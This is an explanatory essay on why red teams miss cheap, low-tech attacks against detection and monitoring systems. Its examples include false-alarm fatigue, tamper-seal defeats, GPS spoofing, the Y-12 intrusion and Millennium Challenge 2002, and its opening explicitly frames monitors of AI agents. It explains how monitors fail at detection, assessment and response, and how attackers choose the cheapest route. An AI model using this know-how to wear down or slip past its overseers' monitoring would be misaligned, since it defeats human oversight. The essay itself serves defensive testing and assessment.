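# Why red teams miss simple, low-tech strategies that defeat sophisticated monitors

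## What red teams and monitors do, and four ways a simple attack is missed

Red teaming means attacking a security system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. The attackers, or the programs they run, are called the red team. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which Western forces played Blue and their opponents played Red. Navies, banks and software companies use red teams today, and so do developers who want to know whether their monitors would catch an AI agent misbehaving.

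Crude methods sometimes defeat expensive detection systems. Schneier (2012), in *Using False Alarms to Disable Security*, relays a police account of a gallery theft. Starting on a Sunday evening, the burglars set off the alarm several times without going in. Guards investigated, found nothing, and disabled at least one alarm. The burglars then entered through a balcony door. Nothing in this account required special tools or an understanding of the sensors. A red team could have tested the same gallery a month earlier and not reported this attack, for any of several quite different reasons.

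### From detector to response

A monitor is the whole arrangement for noticing and stopping unwanted acts. A warehouse that closes at night, for example, might have switches on the doors, a motion sensor in the main aisle and a few cameras. The switches and the sensor are detectors, which turn a physical change into an alarm on a screen at a desk, perhaps across town. In the next step, assessment, someone at the desk works out whether a thief, a cat or the wind set off the alarm. If it was a thief, the response is to send a guard or a police car.

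A detector is only part of a monitor, though buyers tend to treat it as the whole. The RCMP, Canada's federal police, warns in *Fundamentals of Detection Systems in Physical Security* (2025) that electronic intrusion sensors supply only detection, and that the owner has to add cameras, patrols and people who will respond. In its guidance for nuclear sites, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) doesn't count even detection as complete until someone has assessed the cause of the alarm.

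Time ties the parts together. Walls and locks slow a thief down, but as the IAEA points out, only the delay that comes after the first detection helps the response. So the warehouse monitor works if, counting from the first alarm,

time the thief still needs > time to assess the alarm + time for help to arrive.

Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Locks and Alarms* (2020) describes an imaginary art thief who exploits this inequality. He comes in as a tourist, hides in a broom cupboard, emerges at one in the morning, grabs the painting and runs out through the fire exit. The alarm goes off, but he is on his motorbike in under a minute and the police take twelve minutes to arrive, so he gets away with the painting even if every detector works perfectly.

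The assessment of alarms is just as vulnerable. Anderson reports that a false alarm rate above about 15% makes radar operators perform worse, and that most people who respond to intruder alarms work well above that rate. After three to five false alarms at a site in a year, many police forces stop sending a car until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked the site. A thief who causes five false alarms at the warehouse may therefore remove the police response without touching a sensor.

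### Five ways of checking security

The warehouse owner who wants reassurance can buy several kinds of exercise. In *Effective Vulnerability Assessments*, Johnston (2004) complains that some people in the field treat them as basically the same thing. His team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had assessed hundreds of security devices and systems.

In a checklist survey, someone walks around the site with a list. Johnston credits this with catching holes in the fence and guards asleep at their stations, but people tend to stop thinking once the list is complete. A compliance audit compares the site with its stated requirements. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes the computing version, in which examiners check whether policies, configurations and logs conform.

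The remaining exercises involve an attack. In a penetration test, according to a University at Albany glossary (2019), authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to get round the security features of an application, system or network. Federal guidance reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* adds that such a test can measure resistance only "within specified constraints", such as time, resources and skills. A vulnerability assessment, as Johnston uses the term, tries to find and demonstrate weaknesses in a security device, system or programme, and ideally suggests fixes. In a red team exercise, the testers play a particular adversary against the whole organisation. The aim, according to NIST's *red team* glossary entry, is to show the impact of successful attacks and what works for the defenders. The ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025), which banks use for tests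 on live systems, covers people and processes as well as technology.

| Exercise | Question it answers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist survey | Is anything on this list visibly wrong today? | The list runs out |
| Compliance audit | Does the site meet its written requirements? | Every requirement has an answer |
| Penetration test | Can these testers get past this system's defences within these limits? | They get in, or the time runs out |
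| Vulnerability assessment | In what ways could someone defeat this, and what would help? | No natural end; the money runs out |
| Red team exercise | Would this organisation notice and stop this adversary? | The team reaches its goal or an agreed boundary |

*How to Conduct an Adversarial Vulnerability Assessment* (Johnston, 2006) uses an open window to show how a surveyor and an adversarial assessor differ. The surveyor orders someone to close and lock it, while the assessor is delighted and starts wondering what mischief it makes possible.

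People use "red team" loosely for the attackers in any of these tests, but the differences between the tests matter when interpreting a result. Red teams do use crude methods. In 1985, a US Navy team testing base security took a small boat flying the Soviet flag close enough to the submarine base at New London to photograph its dry docks. NIST observes that covert testers, who work without the technical staff's knowledge, normally exploit the most rudimentary weaknesses they find. But they are trying to show the damage an intruder could do, so they don't need to list every way in. A team that enters the warehouse through the loading door has little reason to try the roof, so its report can include one simple attack and miss five others.

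### What makes an attack simple

An attack is simple if it needs little money, skill, time, equipment and inside knowledge, all of which testers can measure. For every successful attack, Johnston wants the final report to give the cost and effort of devising it, the time on site, the preparation off site, the skills involved, the size and price of the tools, and whether the attacker needs information that is not public.

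Product certifiers convert similar measurements into points. Slides from the industry body GlobalPlatform (2026) give the general scales used in the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for multiple experts, knowledge of the target from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets, and elapsed time from 1 for under a week to 19 for more than six months. A low total means that an ordinary person could carry out the attack quickly using public information.

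This is the effort of carrying out an attack, which is separate from the effort of devising it. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has evaluators score the two separately. "Identification" is the effort of creating an attack and showing that it works, and "exploitation" is the effort of repeating it from written instructions. Evaluators then add the scores, so attacks with similar totals can differ greatly in how easy they are to repeat. On elapsed time alone, an attack that takes more than a month to work out and less than an hour to repeat scores 5 + 0 = 5, while one that takes less than an hour to work out and most of a week to repeat scores 0 + 4 = 4. Once instructions for the first attack are on the internet, anyone with the means can repeat it in less than an hour. The guide partly allows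 for this, because the effort of developing a new type of attack stops earning points after a date that the certifiers set.

Door cards show the gap in practice. In 2007, Karsten Nohl and colleagues partly reverse-engineered the chip in the Mifare Classic, a contactless card that opened doors in tens of thousands of buildings. A group at Nijmegen completed the work a year later. This took serious research, but afterwards anyone with suitable equipment and a few moments' possession of a card could copy it, as Anderson recounts in *Locks and Alarms*.

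"Cheap to carry out" and "easy to think of" therefore combine in all four ways:

- Cheap and easy to think of: following an employee through a door that he politely holds open. Anderson finds that this still works at most of the secure sites he visits.
- Cheap and hard to think of: bumping a lock. The intruder inserts a specially cut key, twists it lightly and taps it with a mallet, so that the pins jump and catch in the open position. Unskilled people can do it in seconds to the ordinary cylinder locks on most American homes. Yale patented that lock in 1860, and although the trick had been known for years, it took a paper by two Dutch hobbyists in 2005 to bring it to wide attention.
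- Expensive and easy to think of: drilling through the vault wall. A gang did it in London's Hatton Garden in 2015, through 20 inches of concrete, and left with £14 million in diamonds.
- Expensive and hard to think of: disturbing a smartcard chip at the right spot and the right instant so that it makes a useful mistake. Somebody has to find the spot and the instant first, and then have the equipment to hit them.

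Lock bumping is the troublesome case for a red team. Testers who rank ideas by how much ingenuity they took will rate it as advanced, even though a burglar with a mallet doesn't need that ingenuity to use it.

### Four histories behind one burglary

Suppose a red team tested the warehouse in the spring, and thieves later rob it as the gallery thieves did, by setting off the alarm until nobody comes. Saying that the red team missed this attack could mean that any of four things happened.

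Perhaps the testers spent their week on the sensors and card readers and never thought of wearing out the guard. Johnston regards this as a permanent hazard because the best attacks may never be discovered, or may turn up only when different assessors look. The remedy is to use different people, allow more time, and collect ideas in a way that does not reject the silly ones early.

A tester may also have thought of the attack but been forbidden to try it. The owner may have had a good reason, since if the police withdraw after a handful of false alarms, a test that causes those alarms leaves the warehouse less protected. Other exclusions are hard to notice. Anderson describes thieves in Florida who chose jewellery shops that shared a wall with a business such as a nail salon, which had no reason to install an alarm. They broke into the salon and cut through the wall. A jeweller who commissions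 a test cannot give anyone permission to break into the salon. More imaginative testers would not help in either case. Somebody has to widen the scope, find a safe substitute such as a walk-through with the police and the alarm company, or record that this route remains untested.

In another version, the team tried the attack and it failed because the guards knew a test was on and went out to look every time. On an ordinary wet night in November, with no test scheduled, they would have stopped after the second alarm. NIST prefers covert testing for this reason, since staff who do not expect a test behave as they usually do, though it also warns that covert tests cost more and carry more risk. A two-day visit also gives guards little time to lose patience, and Johnston lists false alarming among the attacks that assessors find hard to model or replicate. In this case, the test needs to be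 more realistic and run for longer.

In the last case, the red team finds the attack and reports it, but nobody acts. Johnston describes a "shoot the messenger" habit in which managers treat the assessors as the threat. He also divides a full assessment into thirteen steps and says many stop at the eighth, when the team has judged which attacks are feasible but has not yet demonstrated them, devised and tested countermeasures, or completed the final report. In his 2006 talk he offers two maxims, that most vulnerabilities have simple and cheap fixes and that the organisation will be reluctant to adopt them. Paying for a better red team would then be a waste of money. The findings have to reach senior managers unedited, and someone has to be responsible for the repair.

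These four ways can be hard to tell apart. Testers who know that false alarms are off limits may stop having ideas about them, so the effect of a rule looks like a lack of imagination. A team that thought of the attack but dropped it for lack of time has effectively narrowed its own scope. If somebody kept the list of ideas, the agreed rules, the log of attempts and the final report, these records are usually enough to show what happened, because each rules out at least one of the four.

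### What famous failures can show

Stories like the gallery theft are easy to collect, but they don show that simple attacks usually win, because the collection includes only successes. Failed attempts are rarely recorded in any detail. A burglar who rattles the warehouse door, hears the alarm and runs away leaves at most a line in a logbook.

A record that lists only successes can mislead. Suppose thieves make 1,000 crude attempts on warehouses and 2% succeed, while specialists make 20 elaborate attempts and half succeed. The record then holds 20 crude successes and 10 elaborate ones. Each crude attempt was 25 times less likely to succeed, but someone reading the record would conclude that crude methods work better. The owners did lose twice as many warehouses to crude methods, and that may be the figure that matters to them, but it doesn't measure how good a detector is against a determined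 amateur.

Press coverage distorts the sample in the opposite direction. Anderson notes that newspapers love the thief who removes the roof tiles and comes down on a rope, but that real thefts are usually simpler. Published cases therefore probably over-represent elaborate thefts among the successes and leave out nearly all the crude failures. Nobody can correct for both biases without knowing how many attempts there were. The IAEA also cautions that the absence of attacks on a site does not prove that its defences deter anyone.

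Hindsight is a separate problem, because people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't. Once the balcony door is in the police report, it looks like the obvious way in. Before the theft, it was one of many possible attacks, and Johnston estimates that an assessor has to rank hundreds or thousands of them. A fairer check would give fresh testers only what the red team knew beforehand and count how many think of using false alarms.

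A single case can prove that an attack is possible and show which part of the monitor failed. To estimate how often such attacks succeed, researchers need to start from a fixed set of targets and record failed attacks as well as successful ones, as the Los Alamos team tried to do with tamper-indicating seals.

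## How often simple attacks defeat advanced detection systems

The best measurements of how often simple attacks work are for tamper-indicating seals, the tapes, cables and bolts that show whether somebody has opened a container. Shippers put them on cargo, election officials on ballot boxes, and inspectors on nuclear material. A seal detects entry rather than preventing it, and it has no alarm, so nobody learns of an opening until an inspector checks the seal.

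### The study of 244 seals

Johnston's team at Los Alamos spent more than ten years attacking tamper-indicating seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* (Johnston, Garcia and Grace, 1995) reports that the team defeated all of the first 79 kinds it tried. By 2006 it had studied 244 kinds, plus about 200 more in less detail. The 244 ranged from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, and the most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More than half were in use for critical purposes, and about 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards, according to *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006).

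To defeat a seal, the attacker had to open and reclose it, or replace it with a counterfeit, without an inspector detecting the attack. Tearing the seal off didn't count. The attacker was one well-practised person working alone with low-tech methods. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, define these as methods that need only fairly inexpensive tools and supplies available to the public. The definition also allows an ordinary machine shop and any information the manufacturer gives to anyone who asks. Some of the attacks in that earlier stage required the manual skill of an average artisan, but many did not.

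The team defeated all 244. Johnston, Warner and colleagues, in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, give these figures for the fastest attack on each seal:

| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62¢ | 9¢ |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

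The means are well above the medians because a minority of hard-to-defeat seals raise them. The team had access to a national laboratory's equipment but never needed it, even for the seals in nuclear use. Johnston and colleagues consider the time taken to devise an attack the most revealing figure, since it suggests that the attacks are fairly obvious. However, that figure covers only the time until someone thought of the attack, and becoming proficient at it often took much longer.

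More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. Across 393 successful attacks, between one and eight per seal, the correlation between a seal's price and its defeat time was r = 0.10, so a linear relationship with price accounts for about 1% of the variation in defeat time. On average, a seal costing $100 more took about 27 seconds longer to defeat. The correlation between a seal's level of technology and its defeat time was 0.19, which accounts for a little under 4% of the variation.

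Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, go further, writing that electronic seals are often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones. That may be true of particular seals, but both correlations are slightly positive, so on average the more expensive and more advanced seals took a little longer to defeat. In the earlier stage of the work, with 94 seals, more expensive seals also needed somewhat more expensive attacks (r = 0.31). A linear correlation is a crude measure when prices vary by a factor of 10,000, though, because a few very expensive seals can dominate it.

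The results also call for caution because the same people devised the attacks, practised them and reported that they worked. They were also designing replacement seals, five of which appear in the paper with the main results. The figures cover only successful attacks, so we can't tell from them how many ideas failed.

At a symposium in 2006, 71 tamper-detection experts examined food and drug packages, some of which a college student on the team had opened with low-tech methods. The experts did no better than guessing, according to *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection* (Johnston and Warner, 2010). The team ran this test too, and it covered only packaging, but people outside the team did the inspecting, which eases the concern that the team was judging its own work.

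The other test came from an outsider, Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist who was an expert witness in a lawsuit over New Jersey's voting machines. He defeated the state's seals on the machines, and after the state replaced them, he defeated the new set in his basement in a day or two. Princeton CITP's *The trick to defeating tamper-indicating seals* describes his methods as ones an amateur could come up with, and they worked when he demonstrated them in court. He writes that the main trick is knowing that seals are generally easy to defeat. A day or two for a few seals is much slower than the Los Alamos team's median of 12 minutes, so that team's experience probably did shorten its times, but it doesn't seem to have changed the outcome.

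I would be wary, though, of carrying the 100% figure over to other detectors.

A seal stores the evidence of tampering until somebody inspects it, which gives the attacker time to hide or erase that evidence. A motion sensor sends its alarm at once, so the thief has to get away before responders arrive. Attackers can also buy identical seals to practise on, but they have no equivalent way to practise against the guards at a particular warehouse.

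### Why advanced devices fall to simple attacks

Johnston and his colleague Jon Warner have offered several explanations, most fully in ASIS International's *The Dr. Who Conundrum* and in Johnston's 2011 talk *Physical Security, Security Theater, and Snake Oil*, which lists eight reasons.

A radio tag is a chip that transmits a serial number when a reader energises it. The tag works with a reader, a radio link, a database and whatever fixes it to the box. An attacker can copy the tag, move it to another box, or tamper with the reader. Warner and Johnston knew nothing about such tags when they began the work for *Limitations & Vulnerabilities of RFID and Contact Memory Devices* (2006), but within two weeks they had demonstrated five ways to defeat them, using less than $20 in parts. They also found that an attacker who could handle a reader for 3 to 30 seconds could make it accept tags that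 weren't there.

Even a device with sophisticated electronics has to interact with the physical world at some point, and its advanced features may protect a different part. For example, vendors of satellite tracking for trucks stress that each truck encrypts the position it reports to headquarters. But the truck calculates that position from civilian satellite signals, which are neither encrypted nor authenticated. If it receives false signals, it will encrypt and send a false position.

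Warner and Johnston (2002), in *A Simple Demonstration that the Global Positioning System is Vulnerable to Spoofing*, used a commercial instrument for testing GPS receivers, which they rented for about $1,000 a week. The software took ten minutes to learn. They made two handheld receivers report false positions on every attempt, in two minutes on average. They had to stay within about 30 feet of the receivers, had no real cargo tracker to test, and concede that the demonstration was hardly a rigorous assessment.

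Many of these devices were never meant for security. Radio tags are good for counting stock, where the problem is honest mistakes. Once a company has them on every pallet, managers start to treat them as protection against theft too, which Johnston and Warner call mission creep. The engineers who design the chips know electronics but often have little experience with deliberate cheating.

The remaining reasons concern the people who operate the monitor. Guards who watch a screen from a distance pay less attention to the thing they are guarding. They may also not understand the device, and few suppliers teach them. Johnston and Warner knew of only two seal companies that offered any teaching material on how to use seals and which attacks to look for. They also describe a "Titanic Effect", in which overconfidence in advanced technology discourages people from looking for crude attacks.

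These explanations are plausible, but the team drew them from experience and did not test them separately. Some apply equally to cheap devices, since a wire seal also depends on a careful inspector. Only the extra parts, the distance and the overconfidence could make an advanced device worse than a cheap one. Johnston and Warner admit that they spent little time on the most expensive tags, which use cryptography, because few customers bought them. They think high technology can improve security and save money if buyers know its limits.

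### The cheapest way in

An attacker needs only one way in, and can choose the cheapest. Suppose a thief has three routes into the warehouse from the previous section:

- defeating the motion sensor electronically, for $50,000
- bribing an employee, for $6,000
- setting off false alarms until nobody responds, for $400.

If the routes cost c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the thief pays

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ),

which here is $400. The owner now buys a better sensor that doubles the cost of defeating it to $100,000. The minimum is still $400, so the thief doesn't even notice. If the owner instead fixes the false alarms, the price of a burglary rises to $6,000, fifteen times as much. It rises no further however good the fix is, because the thief switches to bribery.

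A seal's price can have little effect on how long it takes to defeat. If the extra money buys a tougher body or better electronics, it hardly delays an attacker who was going to fool the inspector anyway.

The argument assumes, among other things, that a thief has many routes. A vault with thick walls may have only two, costing the thief $50,000 and $60,000. Strengthening the defenses on the cheaper route then raises the thief's minimum cost, but by at most $10,000, because the thief can switch to the other route.

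The cost of an attack must also include failed attempts. If the false-alarm trick costs $400 per try and works once in twenty tries, a successful burglary costs $8,000 on average, and any of the nineteen failures might end in arrest. Bribery at $6,000 may then be the better choice. A detector can therefore be worth having even if it only makes crude attempts unreliable.

The difficulty of getting through several barriers adds up only if an attacker has to face them all. In that case, strengthening any barrier on the easiest route helps. Officials often defend weak seals by pointing to the other layers of security. After a video showed how easily some voting-machine seals open, one official told Vice that the video ignored the locked storage and other measures around them. Matthew Bernhard, an election-security researcher, replied that the machines stand unattended for days in school gyms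 and churches before an election, and that the locks there are no harder to defeat than the seals.

Finally, the attacker has to know about the easy method. If only one thief in ten has heard of the false-alarm trick, the other nine have to try something harder, and a better sensor may deter some of them until they learn the trick.

The US military relied on such ignorance with its drones. In December 2009, Siobhan Gorman, Yochi Dreazen and August Cole reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* that militants in Iraq had been recording live video from American aircraft. The video link had no encryption, so the militants could intercept it with programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost about $26 and was sold for capturing other people's satellite downloads.

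Officials told the reporters that the government had known about the open link since the Bosnia campaign in the 1990s, but that the Pentagon assumed local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it. The Pentagon seems not to have foreseen that a software company would do the difficult part and sell the result to anyone. Troops discovered the interceptions in late 2008, when they found drone video on a captured militant's laptop. The drones' cameras had kept working, but militants could watch the video too. Officials had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone.

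### The barrier around Gaza

Strengthening defences against a difficult attack can make a simple one easier if the defender relaxes elsewhere. Israel had built defences above and below ground along its border with Gaza. After the 2021 war, its military concluded that the underground barrier had reduced infiltration to a minimum, according to DW. The army's inquiries, released in February 2025, found that the barrier had pushed Hamas towards plans that avoided tunnels. They also found that confidence in the barrier had led commanders to station fewer troops on the border, as Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*.

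On 7 October 2023, some 5,500 attackers entered Israel through 114 openings in the fence, using 57 drones, six paragliders and seven boats, according to army figures in Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*. They knocked out surveillance cameras and met little resistance for hours. About 1,200 people died and the attackers took 251 hostages, Sasipornkarn writes in *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (2025).

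The attack took thousands of fighters and years of planning, and only the means of crossing the barrier was simple. The details of the crossing are uncertain. Popular accounts say the drones did much to blind the border defences, but a source told Israel Hayom (2025) that the suicide drones did no significant damage.

Israeli intelligence knew much of Hamas's plan before the attack. It had obtained an outline, called "Jericho Wall", in 2018 and a detailed version in May 2022. Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a guide to building up forces. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes testimony that only two or three fairly junior intelligence staff insisted Hamas could carry it out. LBC reports that the army's inquiry found analysts had generally misread the plan as unrealistic or unfeasible. At a meeting in July 2022, the head of the Operations Division ordered preparations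 for a war based on the plan, but nothing was done. The chief of staff at the time of the attack first heard of the document after the war had begun.

The scale of the attack is harder to classify. Accounts of the army's worst case differ. Ynet gives six to eight entry points and several dozen attackers, while Zitun gives about 70 attackers at two places. On Zitun's figure, the real force was nearly eighty times as large. A military official told journalists, "We did not even imagine such a scenario." Yet the captured plan described a much broader assault than the worst case, so somebody in the army had read about one, even if nobody had planned for it. The timing does seem to have surprised the army, despite warning signs the night before. Lappin reports that a later expert panel, whose findings the army released in November 2025, concluded that a lack of information was not the cause of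 the failure.

In the weeks before the attack, the military also set up red teams to question its assumptions about the protests at the fence and about Hamas's intentions. The teams reported at the end of September 2023 and largely agreed with the prevailing view that the Hamas leader, Yahya Sinwar, was not seeking escalation. Investigators later determined that the protests had served as cover for placing explosives along the barrier. It might have been more useful to test what a few thousand people could do to the fence than to assess Sinwar's intentions again.

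Better detection would not have been enough. At the Nahal Oz base, a few hundred yards from Gaza, one soldier was on guard and the tank crews were off standby, according to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*.

Most of this evidence comes from the army's investigation of itself. The panel on "Jericho Wall" has no mandate to examine political leaders, and in October 2026 Israel was still waiting for a state commission of inquiry. Helm writes in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026) that critics of the delay worry about lost evidence and confused testimony.

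### Where advanced detection works

The crimes that a detector prevents leave little record, unlike the 2012 break-in at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons plant, or the 2025 theft at the Louvre. To find prevented crimes, researchers have to compare crime with and without the detector.

Car immobilisers use the same kind of radio tag that Warner and Johnston criticise. The engine won't start unless the car reads the right tag in the key. In 2005, researchers broke the cipher in a widely used version, which by Warner and Johnston's figures left about 130 million tags open to copying. RFID Journal's *RFID Hackers Shock Popular Press* objected that the attack needed special equipment and close access to the key, so petty thieves would gain little from it.

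That claim came from a trade publication defending its industry, but theft data support it. *The Engine Immobiliser: A Non-starter for Car Thieves* (2016), by the economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard, estimates that the EU rule making immobilisers compulsory in new cars from 1998 cut car theft in the Netherlands by about 40% between 1995 and 2008, even after allowing for thieves who turned to older cars without the device. The immobiliser blocked the easy method of starting a car without its key. Thieves could still copy the tag, but most had neither the equipment nor the knowledge.

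*CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled evaluations from four decades and found about 13% less crime in places with cameras than in comparable places without them. The reductions were largest in car parks, and schemes where staff actively watched the screens reduced crime more than those that only recorded. These averages mostly reflect ordinary offenders, so they are weak evidence about someone who has studied a particular site.

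## Setting the scope without excluding cheap attacks

An owner who wants evidence about one site has to commission a test. The first step is to agree on the scope, which sets the parts of the system and the kinds of attack that the testers may cover, and on the rules of engagement, which limit what the testers may do during the test. These decisions exclude many simple, low-tech attacks before the testers start planning.

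### How owners rule out the cheap routes

The warehouse manager who bought the sensors will probably write the first draft of the scope and ask testers to try to defeat the sensors, the door switches and the cameras. Other people then remove attacks from the scope. The company's lawyer deletes bribery, because an employee who accepts the money could lose his job. He also deletes attacks through the wall shared with the business next door. The head of security deletes force, because a guard who surprises a tester in the dark may hurt him. The finance department pays for only one week, which excludes attacks that need more time. The alarm company won't let testers telephone its control room and pretend to be the owner. The manager tells the guards which week the test will take place, because he doesn't want the report to say that a guard was asleep.

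Each of these decisions is reasonable. Together they leave the electronics, which may well be the most expensive part of the monitor to defeat.

Unlike a thief, a tester needs consent from everyone the test affects. Routes through employees, neighbours and suppliers are awkward to test because the owner doesn't control those people, and for the same reason the owner has seldom done much to protect those routes.

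Exclusions also bias the result in a known direction. The warehouse thief could choose between false alarms for $400, bribery for $6,000 and an electronic attack on the sensor for $50,000, and the cheapest route set the price. A test can measure only the minimum over the routes in its scope S, and

min(cᵢ for i in S) ≥ min(cᵢ for all i).

If the owner excludes false alarms and bribery, even a perfect team will report that a burglary costs $50,000, which is 125 times the true cost. Excluding a route can never make the warehouse look easier to rob than it is. Excluding an expensive route, such as a tunnel, does no harm, but the owner can't know that a route is expensive until somebody has estimated its cost.

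### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 fiscal year and had long been known as one of the most secure sites in the country. Early on 28 July 2012, three people cut through three fences around the building that holds its highly enriched uranium, defaced the building and hammered on its outer wall. The details below come from the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

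The guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off. An officer at a post inside the building, right beside the point of entry, checked the area with a camera he could swivel and zoom. The rules allowed this only if the camera was locked in position, partly because an intruder can watch where it points. The camera showed the trespassers coming through the barriers, but the officer didn't notice them. A fixed camera that also covered that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months.

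Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking out of the gun port or the viewing glass. Officers heard the hammering and took it for maintenance work. They told the inspectors that workers often turned up in the dark without warning. The plant's shift office said that an approval process existed for such work, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts.

Nobody sent a patrol promptly. When an officer drove up, he stayed in the vehicle to take a call from a supervisor, and he noticed the trespassers only when they walked over and surrendered. He then let them wander and take things out of their backpacks until the supervisor arrived.

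The trespassers reached the wall of the building with a hammer and a tool for cutting fences. They never got inside, so the intrusion doesn't prove that a thief could have taken uranium.

Two months earlier, in May 2012, another office of the Department of Energy had assessed the site and found a high probability that its systems would detect intruders. After the break-in, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the weapons plants, cited this finding in its comments on the inspectors' draft. The inspectors didn't dispute the finding, but pointed out that the review had covered only the alarm system. The finding held up fairly well on the night of the break-in, because the alarms sounded. Most of the failures came afterwards, in assessing the alarms and responding to them.

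Staff had not tested the detectors thoroughly either. Their tests of security equipment checked only that each device was supplying a "feed". A feature on one device wasn't working, and nobody could tell the inspectors how long it had been out. If it had been working, the guards would probably have detected the trespassers as soon as they entered the fenced zone.

The contracts created the division between equipment and guards. One contractor ran the site, including the security equipment and the tests of its performance. NNSA hired the guards through a second contract and explicitly excluded them from the first. A company that tests only what it manages will therefore stop testing at the point where an alarm reaches a person.

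Broken equipment made the site rely more on those same guards. Federal officials believed they couldn't press the contractor for repairs as long as it had a "compensatory measure" in place, such as sending an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded in an area without a working camera. Both the contractor and the government received a daily list of faulty devices, but neither worked out the combined effect of the faults. The guard contractor had also cut patrols after NNSA told the site to plan for a smaller budget. A senior NNSA security official thought the heavy use of compensatory measures, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent.

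### Multiplying along the chain

The chance that a monitor stops an intruder is the product of the chances at each link:

P(stop) = P(detection) × P(correct assessment, given detection) × P(timely response, given both).

Suppose the three probabilities are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.6, which are invented figures and not estimates for Y-12. Then

P(stop) = 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.285,

or about 0.29. A test of the detector alone gives 95%, and the monitor stops fewer than three intruders in ten.

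Out of 1,000 intrusions, 715 succeed. The detector misses 50 of them, someone dismisses the alarm in 475, and the guards arrive too late in 190. A test of the detector can therefore reveal the cause of only 7% of the successful intrusions. Replacing the detector with a perfect one raises the share of intrusions stopped from 28.5% to 30%. Training the people who assess the alarms until they are right 90% of the time raises it to 51%.

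If a detector scores 0.95 and nothing is known about the other two links, the overall figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. The detector score is an upper limit on that figure, but owners tend to read it as an estimate.

The factors are conditional, which matters if different teams test them on different days. For example, half of all nights might be calm and half windy, with wind causing false alarms. On calm nights, the desk is right 90% of the time and the guards arrive in time 90% of the time. On windy nights, these figures fall to 10% and 30%. Separate tests spread over many nights would find averages of 0.5 and 0.6, as above. Because the desk and the guards do well on the same nights, the true average chance of stopping an intruder is 0.95 × (0.81 + 0.03) / 2, or 0.40, which is higher than the simple product. But a thief who has studied the site will come on a windy night, when the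 chance is about 3%.

A monitor may get more than one chance to stop an intruder. If he has to pass two such arrangements that work independently, the chance of stopping him rises from 0.285 to 1 − 0.715² = 0.49. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because an officer who has decided that the first alarm was nothing, or that the hammering is maintenance, will tend to explain the second alarm in the same way.

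### Millennium Challenge 2002

At Y-12, the test limits came from contracts and habits. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military experiment, the organisers tightened the limits while it was running, and the red team's commander wrote down what they did.

US Joint Forces Command ran the Millennium Challenge 2002 experiment in July and August 2002. It cost $250 million and combined 13,500 people, live ships and aircraft, and a network of 42 computer simulations. In the scenario, set in 2007, Blue (the United States) faced Red, a rogue general who controlled part of a country on the Persian Gulf. The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* says the aim was to assess whether a joint force could carry out "rapid decisive operations" within the decade. These operations relied on operational net assessment, an intelligence process that was supposed to give Blue a thorough understanding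 of its enemy and was the closest thing in the experiment to a monitor.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. "We looked for their weakness and put our strength against it," he told The Washington Post more than twenty years later. He assumed that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent the most sensitive ones by courier. His control towers used flashing lights instead of radio calls to launch aircraft. He told his officers what he wanted to achieve and left the details to them, which reduced the need to communicate.

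On 26 July, Red rehearsed an air attack over land with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft. Blue didn't react, although one of its own intelligence summaries had described Red's training as consistent with a nearly simultaneous strike on a valuable US ship. Van Riper (2002) writes in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* that Blue had by then issued an ultimatum expiring on 27 July and rejected two attempts to talk. He saw no option but to strike first. His missiles are usually said to have sunk sixteen ships, including an aircraft carrier. The National Security Archive (2024) reports in *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* that this took ten minutes.

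Van Riper's attack was only partly simple. He hid the preparations by using couriers and lamps, but the strike itself required an arsenal of missiles. Although the popular version of the story says small boats beat the US Navy, Van Riper himself lists small boats, fishing vessels, pirates and captured freighters among the assets that had "minimal effects". The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (2002) had already noted, from leaks, how well he used conventional forces.

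A retired naval officer calculated Blue's losses from the simulation's data. After a fault was found to have kept Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, he removed every hit by those missiles, and the total fell by one ship. The controllers nevertheless ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they based this number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise".

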